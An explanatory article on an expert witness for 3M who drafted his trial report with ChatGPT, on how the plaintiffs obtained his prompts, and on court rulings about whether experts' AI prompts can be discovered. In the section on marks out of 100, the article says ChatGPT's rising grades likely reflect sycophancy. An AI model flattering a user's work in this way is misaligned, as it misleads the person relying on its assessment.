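# The 3M expert witness whose ChatGPT prompts were used against him at trial

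## The explosion, the claims against 3M and the expert's task

In August 2026 a jury in Harris County, Texas, found the manufacturer 3M 30% responsible for an explosion that had killed three people in Houston in 2020, and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors. 3M had hired an engineer named Autenrieth as an expert witness, meaning a person who may give opinions in court because of special knowledge. He used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to prepare his written report. The plaintiffs' lawyers got hold of what he had typed into it, called him to the stand and questioned him about it. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported the episode for the news site 404 Media on 17 August, working from court transcripts and other case records. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* followed on 18 September, with the quotation "They have biases" in its headline. According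 to CBS News, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT created more than 80% of the report, and one of the engineer's requests to it was to show "how 3M is 0% at fault". (CBS News gives his first name as Jason. In Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) and in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, he is Josh.)

### How the gas got out, and why no alarm sounded

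Watson Grinding and Manufacturing, a Houston company with about 130 employees, coated metal parts for refineries, offshore drilling and similar uses. Its workers sprayed the coatings with guns that burned propylene, a flammable gas heavier than air. Pipes carried the gas from a 2,000-gallon outdoor tank to spray booths, most of them in one building. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Propylene Release and Explosion at Watson Grinding* (2023) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no power to punish anyone for them.

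In Booth 4, Watson Grinding had replaced rigid copper tubing with a rubber hose of a grade meant for acetylene and oxygen. The oils in propylene dry out that kind of rubber, which then cracks and stiffens. The company had also stopped buying hoses with factory-fitted ends and left the booth operators to crimp (squeeze) on the metal fittings without formal training. Some time in the night of 23 January 2020, the hose, degraded and badly crimped, came off its fitting and propylene began to leak.

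The loose hose led to an explosion that destroyed the building. Closing either of two hand-operated valves at the tank would have cut off the supply, but the coating supervisor had left both open that evening. The company had no written shutdown procedure. The supervisor usually closed a valve only when nobody planned to be at work for at least 24 hours, because reopening it slowed the morning start.

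The lawsuits against 3M concern the remaining safeguard, an automatic gas detection and shutoff system. After a propylene explosion at Watson Grinding injured two workers in 2008, the company rebuilt and put gas detectors in six of the eight booths that used propylene. In the original design, a detector that sensed gas sent a signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer. The PLC then set off sirens, spoken warnings and flashing beacons, started the booth's exhaust fan, and closed two valves, one in the booth and one at the tank. By January 2020 the detectors no longer had a working connection to the PLC, so even a freshly calibrated detector in perfect order could not trigger any of these responses. The board concluded that a working system would probably have prevented the dangerous build-up of gas.

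Shortly before 4 a.m. on 24 January, a maintenance technician who had come in early to use the company gym smelled propylene. He and a colleague walked to the coating building and heard a loud hissing inside. He texted the coating supervisor and phoned the plant manager, but neither told him to evacuate the site. At about 4:24 a booth operator arrived for work, went in and probably switched on the lights, which were ordinary electrical fittings not built for a room full of flammable gas.

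The explosion killed the technician and the operator. A neighbour died two weeks later of injuries he suffered in his house. The blast affected more than 450 structures, some severely. Watson Grinding filed for bankruptcy on 6 February and no longer exists.

Federal law bars the use of the board's conclusions, findings and recommendations in any lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Each side therefore had to prove its own account of the engineering to the jury, which is a large part of why expert witnesses mattered in this litigation.

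### What the plaintiffs say 3M did wrong, and 3M's answer

More than 2,600 people and businesses sued over the explosion, and the courts grouped their cases before trial. The claims against 3M concern Watson Grinding's gas detectors. According to EZ Newswire's *Jury Awards $118 Million to Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2025), a press release from one of the plaintiffs' law firms, Watson Grinding paid 3M to service and maintain the detection equipment over a two-year period, and 3M's work fell short of the standard of care (what a reasonably careful company or professional would have done in the same position). Some of the cases also involve Detcon, a company 3M sold to Teledyne. The first group of plaintiffs to reach a verdict had sued both 3M and Teledyne-Detcon.

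Arnold & Itkin, the plaintiffs' lead law firm in the August 2026 trial, gives the most specific version of the accusation. It says the sensors "were never properly wired" into Watson Grinding's control system, and that the defect remained after service visits in 2017, 2018 and 2019. At the last visit, in the summer of 2019, a man who said he worked for 3M "left Watson believing the problem was fixed", according to the firm. The plaintiffs argued that 3M actually knew of the danger and carried on with conscious indifference to the people around the plant, a much more serious charge than carelessness.

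The best source for the arguments on both sides is Casady (2026), *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*, published by the legal news site The Texas Lawbook. It covers a trial that ended in May 2026, three months before the one in which Autenrieth testified. The plaintiffs in the May trial were business owners, but some of the same lawyers represented them and the dispute about the detectors was the same. They said that 3M had failed to service the system properly and had not made clear to Watson Grinding that an "open loop fault" between the detectors and the PLC had to be repaired before the system could work at all. Their lawyer Rob Kwok argued in closing that 3M should have shut down Watson Grinding's operations if it found something wrong with the system. Another of their lawyers asked John Watson, Watson Grinding's former chief executive, whether he would have approved buying strobe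 lights and alarm bells if 3M had offered them, and he answered, "Yes, I thought we had that in place already."

3M replied that its technicians had pointed out the missing connection several times during routine servicing and that Watson Grinding's managers never acted. Its lawyer Steve Schleicher compared the PLC to a brain and the alarm to a mouth, and said that the mouth can't speak if the brain won't listen. 3M blamed a "culture of carelessness" at the plant, citing the wrong hose, the open valves, the household light switch and the emergency stop button that nobody pressed when employees suspected a leak. John Watson agreed on the stand that the explosion would not have happened if employees had turned off the gas at the end of the day.

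3M also made a purely legal defence in its appeal against an earlier verdict. It argued that a company cannot be liable for harm that it had no duty to prevent or did not in any reasonable sense cause. Teledyne-Detcon warned in its brief that technicians hired for a limited job would otherwise owe strangers a duty to correct their customers' other problems. 3M added that Watson Grinding's bankruptcy had turned the litigation into a "quest for entities to blame".

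The safety board's findings partly help 3M. The board found that the detectors had once been connected to the PLC, and that Watson Grinding itself disabled the safety function by disconnecting the system several years before the explosion. Contractors who came to calibrate the sensors in 2013, 2016 and 2019 all raised the missing connection in writing. The system's designer saw it dismantled in 2016 and recommended a proper assessment of the booths, which Watson Grinding did not carry out. Two weeks before the explosion, its managers discussed that the detectors were not connected and needed fixing.

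If those dates are right, the fault was on record four years before the first service visit that Arnold & Itkin lists, so it is hard to argue that 3M created it. But that was only part of the plaintiffs' case. The board did not name the calibration contractors, so its findings do not establish that the 2019 warning came from 3M. It also did not judge whether any of the warnings was clear or urgent enough. It advised plants that handle the gas to test that the whole system works, as well as calibrating the sensors. The two sides were roughly fighting about whether a contractor hired to service the detectors should have done the same, or at least done more than leave a written note.

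### What an expert witness is for

Most jurors don't know what a careful gas-detector technician does when he finds a sensor that isn't connected to anything. They don't know whether he would note it on the service sheet or telephone the plant manager, or whether he would test the chain from sensor to valve or only the part he came to calibrate. An ordinary witness can tell the jury what the technician did, but courts let expert witnesses give opinions because judging whether that was good enough takes knowledge of the trade.

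The party that wants an expert opinion usually finds and pays the expert. 3M hired Autenrieth, of Knighthawk Engineering, at $475 an hour. Plagiarism Today puts the total at $90,000, which would be about 190 hours of work. The payment is not irregular in itself, and the other side can tell the jury how much the expert earned.

An expert witness's conclusion must not depend on the fee. The Plagiarism Today article, written by someone who regularly serves as an expert witness in plagiarism and copyright cases, says that the work must be the expert's own and come from the expert's own knowledge and experience, and that the expert must represent both expertise and findings faithfully. The writer also acknowledges a pull toward the client's side, since an expert who does the job well can help the client win. The duty matters because jurors know that a lawyer argues for a client and can discount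 the argument accordingly, but an expert testifies under oath about things they mostly can't check. The testimony is worth having only if the expert would have told the client something unwelcome had the facts supported it.

The other side can test this before trial, during discovery, when each party must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The expert sets out opinions and the grounds for them in an expert report (Autenrieth's was 30 pages long), which goes to the opposing lawyers. They can then question the expert under oath in a deposition, which is recorded word for word, and use the record at trial if the expert's answers later change.

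Experts who use ChatGPT can leave a kind of document that experts did not have ten years ago. The chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained to produce text that fits what the user supplies. Anything the user types or uploads is a prompt, and the stored record of the prompts and the chatbot's answers is a chat log. A finished expert report contains a conclusion and the reasons offered for it, and a chat log can also show which came first.

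### Careful work and percentages of fault

According to Plagiarism Today, 3M hired Autenrieth to prepare an independent report on the incident. The central engineering question was whether 3M's work on the detectors had met the standard of care, a phrase Autenrieth used in a prompt that Koebler quotes. An engineer can answer that question by comparing the service records and the contract with what the manufacturer's instructions and industry guidance require of a technician.

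The jury also had to divide responsibility for the explosion among the parties in percentages, which lawyers call apportionment. This is easy to confuse with deciding whether 3M serviced the detectors carefully, because if 3M did everything a careful service company would have done, its share should be zero. But 3M could have serviced them badly and still deserve zero, because it had no legal duty to the neighbours or because Watson Grinding would have ignored a better warning, as it ignored the ones it got. If an engineer does find a lapse, somebody still has to weigh it against the hose, the open valves and the managers who knew to arrive at 10% or 50%, and there is no instrument or industry standard for doing that.

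Kwok told the jury in the spring 2026 trial that it was a "shared responsibility case", The Texas Lawbook reported, and asked jurors to assign 3M 75% of the responsibility. They assigned it none, although a different jury had assigned it 49% in November 2025. The two trials had different plaintiffs and slightly different evidence, but involved the same detectors and service visits.

An engineer could therefore have testified, if he believed it, that noting the fault and telling the customer was accepted practice in the trade. The jury might have found that useful whatever percentages of fault it assigned. The claim that 3M was "0% at fault" is broader because it involves Watson Grinding's conduct, what caused the explosion and what 3M owed to people it had never dealt with. It was also the result 3M wanted from the trial.

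## How the report was written with ChatGPT

The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained Autenrieth's 350 pages of conversations with ChatGPT about the case after noticing what looked like AI-written text in one of his documents. The log contains his requests and the chatbot's responses, but not what he read, thought or rewrote away from the chatbot. His defence depends heavily on that work.

### The first prompt and a draft in 17 minutes

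Autenrieth gave ChatGPT his résumé and files from the case, and asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would defend 3M's standard of care and show that the company was 0% at fault. *AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026), a column for the Australian site The Point, dates this first prompt to 10 June. Irish Legal News' *US* gives a longer version, in which he also asked ChatGPT to show "how my background and experience is well suited to render this professional opinion".

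In his prompt, Autenrieth therefore took for granted that 3M's technician had worked carefully, that 3M deserved no share of the blame, and that he himself was the right person to say so. He did not ask whether the service records suggested otherwise.

After 16 minutes and 57 seconds, ChatGPT returned a draft in 14 sections. It was in the first person, as expert reports normally are, and Swift quotes its opening: "I have been asked to evaluate whether 3M" had met the standard of care through its gas detection technician. That may fairly describe what 3M hired Autenrieth to do, but Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT to defend 3M. Anyone who read the draft without the prompt would have thought its reasoning started from an open question.

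Further down the same page, the draft acknowledged that dividing legal fault was a matter for the court. It then concluded that 3M bore "0% technical causative responsibility".

Adding "technical" doesn't give an engineer a way to measure a share of responsibility, though that phrase sounds like a measurement. The disconnected detectors are a serious argument for 3M, but an engineer can't calculate a percentage from them.

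Swift, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, thinks the instruction was put in writing only because it was meant for a machine. He argues that a human assistant would have known who was paying and understood what was wanted, whereas a user has to tell a chatbot explicitly. He is probably right about how people behave, but he overstates how explicit they need to be. A language model that has 3M's name, the case files and a request for a defence expert's report could infer which conclusion would be welcome. Autenrieth may have been blunt because people are blunt with chatbots and don't expect anyone else to read what they type.

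### The rebuttal and the photographs

Autenrieth kept using ChatGPT after the first draft, for example by asking it to rebut the opposing expert. Rebuttals are an ordinary part of an expert's job, and a good one can help a jury by finding a wrong assumption or a misread service record. But an expert is also supposed to judge which of the opponent's points are correct and concede them, and asking ChatGPT for a rebuttal doesn't encourage it to concede anything.

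In another exchange, Plagiarism Today reports, he uploaded images of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

It looks bad that an expert 3M was paying for his knowledge of gas detection asked a chatbot to identify a gas detector, but there are also more innocent explanations. Autenrieth is a mechanical engineer, and an engineer who understands how such systems work may still not recognise a particular manufacturer's part in a photograph. He may also have known the answer and wanted a description to put in the report, or wanted to see whether ChatGPT could read the image. The question alone doesn't show why he asked it.

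If he checked ChatGPT's answer against the manufacturer's manual, it had saved him a search, but if he relied on it, part of his expert opinion rested on an identification he couldn't vouch for himself. His question looks worse next to the first prompt, in which he had asked ChatGPT to explain why his background suited him to give the opinion.

### ChatGPT attacks the "0% responsible" sentence

Autenrieth also asked ChatGPT to read the report as a lawyer for the plaintiffs would, looking for weaknesses. This is a sensible use of a chatbot, because experts expect hostile questioning and it's better to find a bad sentence before testifying.

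ChatGPT's answer criticized the statement that 3M was "0% responsible" on the grounds that it was not an engineering conclusion. The sentence was then removed from the report.

The criticism was correct, since dividing the blame was the jury's job. A cross-examiner would also have asked Autenrieth how he calculated the figure.

Autenrieth's first prompt asked ChatGPT for a report showing 0% fault. In response to a later prompt, ChatGPT wrote that an engineer couldn't properly make that claim. The responses differed because the first prompt called for a defence of the claim and the later one called for an attack on it.

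Removing the sentence made the report more accurate, because an engineer couldn't support that claim. But it also made it harder to tell that the remaining arguments weren't independent, since ChatGPT had assembled them under the instruction to reach 0%. To undo the effect of the first prompt, Autenrieth would have had to check the remaining opinions against the service records, including any that were inconvenient for 3M.

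He could have used ChatGPT for some of that as well. He could have asked it, "What in these files suggests that the technician fell short?" as easily as he could ask it to play opposing counsel. That question might have turned up a reason to change the opinion, rather than only weaknesses in the report as written.

### Marks out of 100

Autenrieth had ChatGPT grade the drafts repeatedly, and the marks rose as high as 97 out of 100.

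The grade of 97 is very weak evidence that the report was right. It came from the same chatbot that had written most of the text, and language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A more basic problem is that the marks had no agreed scale. A report can be clear, well organised and persuasive enough to deserve a high mark as a piece of writing, and still be wrong about what a careful technician would have done in 2019. A grade can be useful for editing if it comes with remarks about problems such as a missing definition or a section that contradicts another.

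The rising marks from ChatGPT show at most that the drafts were getting closer to whatever it scored highly. The expert could have tested the report's substance by comparing it with the maintenance contract, or by asking another gas-detection engineer to read it without knowing which side had commissioned it.

### How much of the final report was ChatGPT's

According to Irish Legal News, large parts of the 30-page report were identical to what ChatGPT had first produced. Koebler writes that Autenrieth used ChatGPT for "significant portions" of it. Accounts differ on the exact amount.

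The plaintiffs' lawyer said that ChatGPT wrote 85% to 90% of the report. Irish Legal News writes that the report "was found to be" that much ChatGPT, which makes the lawyer's figure sound like a ruling or a test result. CBS News instead attributes its figure of "more than 80%" to the plaintiffs. Accounts differ on whether Autenrieth accepted the lawyer's figure or answered "If you say so", which neither disputes nor confirms it. Irish Legal News does report that he admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had created most of the report.

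Plagiarism Today writes that "the document" was almost entirely AI-generated. It's unclear whether this means the report or a separate five-page document called a "citation overlay", which first made the plaintiffs' lawyers suspicious.

These percentages also depend on what one counts. A program that looks for identical wording would miss a paragraph whose argument came from ChatGPT but whose sentences Autenrieth had rephrased. It would also attribute his employment history to ChatGPT if he had supplied the facts in his résumé and ChatGPT had only set them out. Even if ChatGPT wrote 85% of the words, it did not necessarily supply 85% of the opinions, which are what an expert swears to. The safest statement is that ChatGPT produced most of the text, which Autenrieth reportedly conceded.

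### Autenrieth's defence

Autenrieth answered that the opinions in the report were his own. He described the AI draft as a "straw man" to build on and said he changed what he disagreed with. He also stood by his credentials as an expert.

"Straw man" here is the term engineers and managers use for a rough first proposal, offered for others to criticise and improve, rather than the debating term for a weak version of an opponent's argument. On this account, ChatGPT gave him something to react to, and he kept only the text he agreed with.

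This could be true even if he kept nearly all the wording. An engineer might read the case files, conclude that 3M's technician had done what the trade expects, and only then ask ChatGPT to write up the conclusion. The prompt would look the same. Using ChatGPT this way is not so different from dictating to a capable assistant. Notes or calculations from before 10 June would be good evidence that he formed his opinion first.

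The deleted sentence gives his account some support, since it shows that he did not submit the first draft unchanged. The 350 pages of conversation, nearly twelve for every page of the report, also give it some support, although a log that contains several complete drafts can get long without much thought from the user.

However, the best-documented change of substance followed an objection that ChatGPT raised. That is weaker evidence of an engineer's judgement than a change he made because he knew something the chatbot didn't. Large passages also stayed the same, and the unchanged text doesn't show whether he examined each passage and agreed with it or found it plausible and moved on.

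The wording of the first prompt is harder for him to explain. Someone who has already concluded that the technician's work was adequate can reasonably ask for help defending that conclusion. But he can't have reached "0% at fault" by engineering alone, for the reason ChatGPT later gave him, so at least that part of the prompt came from what 3M needed at trial.

### The bill

The reported bill was for 174 hours at $475 an hour, which comes to $82,650. News reports give the total paid to Knighthawk Engineering, the firm the expert worked for, as about $90,000. Rounding, expenses or a colleague's time might explain the $7,350 difference, but these are guesses. The 174 hours are a better figure than the 190 or so found by dividing $90,000 by the hourly rate.

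The 17-minute ChatGPT exchange that produced the first draft took up less than 0.2% of that time, or about $135 of the $90,000 3M paid. Reading the records of a case this size takes many hours, and so does revising a technical report. But the total doesn't separate the hours he spent on the evidence from those he spent asking for another draft or grade, and his claim that the opinions were his own depends mostly on the hours he spent on the evidence.

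## How the plaintiffs got the prompts, and when courts order it

### The Citation Overlay

Autenrieth's chat log came out because the plaintiffs' lawyers, including Will Moye, demanded his prompts. They thought a five-page exhibit called a "Citation Overlay" read like AI output. *Show Your Work*, a post by the lawyer Bacina about experts and AI, describes the exhibit as a comparison of Autenrieth's report with another expert's.

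Plagiarism Today reports that Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours to allow time to collect the logs. According to Irish Legal News, the request for them went to 3M's lawyers. The resulting log was 350 pages long, or 365 by Forbes' count.

The lawyers had started with a hunch based on prose style. Style is poor evidence that a machine wrote something, but a hunch can be enough to justify a question at a deposition. Three hours is enough time to print the conversations saved in a ChatGPT account, but not to find out from OpenAI whether any are missing, so the 350 pages are a minimum.

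No published account mentions a motion, a hearing or a judge's order about the log, so 3M's side seems to have handed over the pages on demand, without a ruling. Lawyers do sometimes telephone the judge when a deposition breaks down, but the accounts mention no such call. 3M's lawyers may have expected to lose the argument, or may not have known what the log contained. They also had little time to fight, since Autenrieth typed his first prompt on 10 June and the jury reached its verdict in August.

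The episode sets no precedent. Koebler writes that the case shows an expert's prompts "can be discoverable", and Moye told 404 Media that lawyers can "subpoena the prompts". They may well be right about what a court would do, but here the plaintiffs asked for the prompts and the other side provided them without a court order. Even an order from the trial judge wouldn't have bound any other court.

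### What a Texas judge would have had to decide

Rule 195.5 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party that has hired a testifying expert to disclose the general substance of the expert's opinions, a brief summary of their basis, and the expert's qualifications and pay. The party must also hand over all documents "provided to, reviewed by, or prepared by or for the expert" in anticipation of the testimony.

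The same rule protects draft reports, "regardless of the form in which the draft is recorded". It also protects communications between the expert and the party's lawyer, except those about the expert's pay, facts the lawyer supplied and the expert considered, or assumptions the lawyer supplied and the expert relied on.

3M could have argued that the log was mostly drafts, since it contained ChatGPT's 14-section first version and later ones, and writing them in a chat window doesn't change what they are. Prompts can also be hard to separate from drafts, because an instruction to rewrite a paragraph often reveals what the paragraph said. Drafts are protected so that an expert can write something bad, reconsider and delete it without having to explain it to a jury. Autenrieth's deleted sentence about 3M being "0% responsible" is a fair example of what the protection is meant to cover.

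The plaintiffs could have pointed to the breadth of the list. Autenrieth prepared the prompts and reviewed the answers for his testimony. The protection for communications with lawyers wouldn't have helped 3M, because ChatGPT was not its lawyer. If 3M's lawyers had supplied wording for a prompt, they could have claimed protection for that wording, unless it was an assumption that Autenrieth relied on.

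A judge would probably have protected part of the log and ordered the rest disclosed. The complete drafts look protected, while the photographs of gas detection equipment and ChatGPT's description of them look like material the expert reviewed. The requests for grades and criticism are harder to classify, because they are comments on a draft rather than drafts. The first prompt is probably not protected, because Autenrieth wrote it before any draft existed.

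Under that split, the plaintiffs would have kept the request to show that 3M was "0% at fault" but lost the first draft. They couldn't then have compared ChatGPT's text with the final report at trial and argued that most of the words were the same. So 3M had something to gain from objecting, even if it was bound to lose on the most damaging prompt.

However, the protection for drafts may not have applied. Texas added it in amendments that cover suits filed from 1 January 2021, and the explosion happened in January 2020. If the August plaintiffs sued in 2020, the older rules governed their case. Those rules had the same broad list of documents but did not expressly protect drafts, so 3M would have had a much weaker argument.

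### The federal rule is narrower

In federal court, Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a hired expert to sign a report containing all the expert's opinions, "the basis and reasons for them", and the "facts or data considered" in forming them. "Considered" is broader than "relied on" because it includes facts the expert looked at and rejected. Unlike the Texas list, though, the rule doesn't cover every document the expert prepared.

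Texas modelled its rule on federal Rule 26(b)(4), which protects drafts and lawyer-expert communications in nearly the same words. A federal court can still order a party to produce a draft if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere. The committee that wrote the federal protections in 2010 explained that lawyers can still ask how an expert developed an opinion, and about the expert's conversations with anyone other than the party's lawyers. The committee was thinking of people, but nothing in the rule protects a conversation with a chatbot more than one with a colleague.

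Under these rules, Autenrieth's drafts would have been fairly safe from disclosure, and ChatGPT's description of the photographs would count as data he considered. His first prompt would have been harder for the plaintiffs to get, because a request for a conclusion is neither a fact nor data. They would have had to argue that it was part of the basis for his opinions or part of his method. A federal judge accepted the argument about method for the first time in May 2026, in a case where the expert had used AI for a quite different purpose.

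### Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell and other companies in 2021, alleging that they had failed to prepare a petroleum terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for rising seas and stronger storms. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to give an opinion on what Shell knew about those risks and when. This required reviewing the internal records Shell had produced in discovery.

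Oreskes and her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used AI to narrow down the records. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, reports that they used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on a Microsoft cloud server that CLF said was for this case only. CLF said the models returned lists of document numbers. Oreskes testified in September 2025 that she had used "AI as a sieve". She said she had then reviewed every document it picked out, and that AI had generated nothing in her report.

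In December 2025 Shell and its co-defendants asked the court to order CLF to hand over the prompts and the models' outputs. They also complained that the team had put confidential documents into an outside company's AI system, but the parties settled that point in April. Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish, who handled pretrial disputes in the case, decided the rest on 18 May 2026 in a short docket entry.

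Farrish ruled for Shell, reasoning that "[a]n expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery" and that the way Oreskes narrowed the documents was part of her methodology. *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (Volokh, 2026) reproduces the central passage of the ruling.

This makes sense for a historian's opinion, because Oreskes's conclusions about Shell's knowledge depended on which records she read. If the models had left out memos that helped Shell, she couldn't have found that out by carefully reading the documents they selected. Shell needed to see the instructions to judge whether the selection was fair.

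Farrish rejected all three of CLF's arguments. CLF first argued that an expert's prompts were entirely outside the scope of discovery, but the finding about method defeated that argument.

CLF then argued that prompts were notes, which the parties had exempted from discovery, along with experts' drafts and correspondence, in an August 2024 agreement. Farrish had already held in the same case that an agreement must be "quite clear" before it can keep relevant material out. This one did not mention AI, and he didn't think it was clear that a prompt was a note.

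Finally, CLF said it had no prompts to produce, because Oreskes had used search terms, which it had already disclosed. Courts usually accept a party's word that a document doesn't exist. But Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in a written declaration, and Farrish thought this gave Shell evidence for doubting CLF's claim.

CLF's distinction is weaker than it sounds because, as Minerva26 points out, a language model has no separate mode for search terms. To find documents about sea-level rise, a user has to give the model an instruction, such as to list every document that discusses the subject. The model then has to interpret "discusses", and a slightly different instruction might have produced a different list. Shell couldn't work out the instruction from the search terms alone.

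Farrish didn't find that CLF was hiding anything. He ordered it to disclose any further prompts or to confirm formally, after a diligent search, that there were none, and warned of sanctions if that confirmation proved untrue. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* notes that the order covered prompts and queries but did not require CLF to produce every output. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026), a summary drawn from the docket, adds that the order left open how courts should treat lawyers' own prompts.

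### The stay and the November ruling

On 1 June, the day the responses were due, CLF asked the district judge, Vernon Oliver, to review the order and suspend it in the meantime. Shell opposed any delay. eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026) quotes Shell's brief: "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules." Oliver suspended the order on 3 June.

*Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out CLF's main objections. CLF said Farrish had applied the broad relevance test for ordinary discovery when he should have asked only which "facts or data" Oreskes considered. It argued that the one precedent he cited for discovery of an expert's method was about discovery of facts and did not involve experts. CLF also objected that Shell had filed its motion too late and had asked for the prompts only in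 emails and letters, never in a formal request.

The missing formal request did not decide the matter, though in June Minerva26 had thought it was the objection most likely to. That was a reasonable guess, because a judge could have cancelled the order on that ground without addressing AI.

Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that Oliver overruled every objection and affirmed the whole order in November 2026. In September 2025 CLF had answered Shell's emailed requests with signed objections, none of which concerned the use of email. Oliver gave CLF until 18 December 2026 to comply.

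As a second reason, he held that the prompts Oreskes's team used to decide which documents she would review were part of "the basis" for her opinions. This goes further than Farrish did. The party that hired an expert has to disclose the basis for the expert's opinions with the report, even if nobody asks, whereas the other side has to request prompts that are only part of the expert's method. Under that reading, the prompts in the 3M case would have been due with the expert's report, without anyone having to notice a suspicious exhibit.

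It's less clear how the ruling would apply to a log like Autenrieth's. The Connecticut dispute was about Oreskes's team using AI to select documents for her to read, while Autenrieth used it to write his sworn testimony. An expert who drafted with ChatGPT could therefore accept everything Oliver decided and still claim that most of the log was protected drafts. Even then, the first prompt would be hard to withhold, because if an instruction to find documents is part of the basis for an opinion, the argument is at least as strong for an instruction to reach a particular opinion.

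The decision doesn't bind other federal judges or Texas state courts, which apply their own rule. It also came three months after the verdict against 3M. While Autenrieth was preparing his evidence, Farrish's order either was suspended or had never applied to him. Bacina noted soon after the 3M story broke that there was no appellate guidance in the United States, and Oliver's ruling is another trial court decision.

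Whether courts protect other people's prompts has depended mainly on who typed them and why. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant used a public AI service without their lawyer's direction, and the court refused to protect the conversations. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a litigant without a lawyer used AI to prepare the case, and the court protected the material. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) argues that both courts asked their usual questions about confidentiality and preparation for litigation, and that AI only presented new facts.

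*Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order closer to the expert's position. The court protected prompts that lawyers had drafted but no testifying witness had used. It ordered production of prompts that lawyers had given to investigators or client witnesses, because the testimony had waived the protection. A party that wants the jury to believe an AI result has to show the other side how many attempts it took.

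### Whether experts' prompts should stay private

There is a serious case against making experts hand over their chatbot logs, and much of it predates chatbots. The committee behind the 2010 federal protections was responding to a period when experts' drafts and conversations with lawyers were often open to discovery. Experts avoided taking notes, and lawyers sometimes hired a second expert who would never testify, so that they could talk freely. This made litigation more expensive without making the opinions more honest.

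A chat log leaves an expert more exposed than a draft does, because people type half-formed questions into a chatbot. An expert might ask for the best defence of 3M and then for the best attack on it. A lawyer who reads only the first request to a jury can make it look like Autenrieth's prompts.

Mayer Brown also expects disclosure to be expensive. The firm warns of demands for every refinement and system instruction, even where the expert used AI only for preliminary work and discarded the results. The burden seems modest for a single ChatGPT account, since someone collected Autenrieth's log in an afternoon, but it could be much larger for a team that sends thousands of automated requests to a model while sorting documents.

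Swift expects that people will stop being candid with AI tools once they know that opponents can read the logs, and that "Don't prompt the AI tool on the company account" will become standard advice. Or, he says, they will ask for five framings of an issue and pick the one they like, which "leaves no record of what you were after".

The reply to the privacy argument is that the rules protect conversations with lawyers largely to protect the lawyers' strategy, and an expert who consults a chatbot has no such strategy to protect. Jurors would also reasonably want to know whether the expert's instructions to the chatbot already contained the opinion. One request quoted out of context could mislead them, but the expert can point to the rest of the log, which would help an expert who really had tested both sides.

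Swift is right that candour will decline, though his five framings wouldn't leave the expert completely safe. The log would still contain all five, and a lawyer could ask why the expert chose the most favourable. If there is no log, a lawyer can still ask the expert under oath whether AI wrote the report. But a cautious expert could leave the 0% out of the prompt and might get much the same draft. Disclosure will therefore work best against people who haven't considered that lawyers might see their prompts. That was also true of emails, and courts kept ordering their disclosure even though some people learned to use the telephone instead.

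A workable compromise would be to disclose the prompts and the facts the chatbot supplied, but protect the full drafts. Experts could still write rough drafts in private, and the opposing side could see what they asked the chatbot to do, which is the most useful part of the log for judging their independence.

### Keeping the log

None of this helps if the log no longer exists. Federal Rule 37(e) requires a party to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information relevant to a lawsuit. If the information is lost through carelessness and can't be replaced, the court can order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. The court can impose the most severe penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. Texas law is similar. In *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014),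 the Texas Supreme Court held that judges should normally give that instruction only if a party destroyed evidence on purpose.

By June 2026 the Watson Grinding litigation was six years old, so 3M couldn't have claimed that it didn't expect a lawsuit. If Autenrieth had deleted his conversations before the deposition, the dispute would have been about whether a party has to keep an expert's chat log. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert’s AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns that companies risk losing the expert's testimony if they fail to preserve or disclose such material.

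CLF is now close to having that problem. In August 2025 it told Shell that no experimental prompts had been stored. In December Kaurov declared, "I did not export or preserve a complete native prompt/output log." By June 2026 CLF maintained that no log existed in any form. Minerva26 argues that CLF also has to ask Microsoft, which may keep prompts temporarily to check for abuse. If Kaurov had set the service to keep nothing, CLF may have to explain why nobody saved a copy.

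Treating this as concealment would be harsh, because Kaurov ran the review between March and July 2025, about a year before Farrish's order, which was apparently the first of its kind. An expert who starts work in federal court now has much less excuse.

The settings that protect confidential documents also make it harder to keep a record of prompts. Parties often have to promise to keep discovery material confidential, and ComplexDiscovery's *Prompt privacy* describes a Kansas federal court that barred the use of public AI tools on any of it. An obvious way to reassure an opponent is zero data retention, under which the AI provider stores neither prompts nor outputs, but then the provider has no log to hand over later.

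Prosecutors have also begun to look at zero data retention. A Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026 specifically mentions the setting and directs prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people told an AI system to do and what it did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memorandum concerns companies under investigation, not expert witnesses, and it creates no new legal duty to keep records. But a company that has to justify the setting to a prosecutor will probably want its experts to be able to justify it too.

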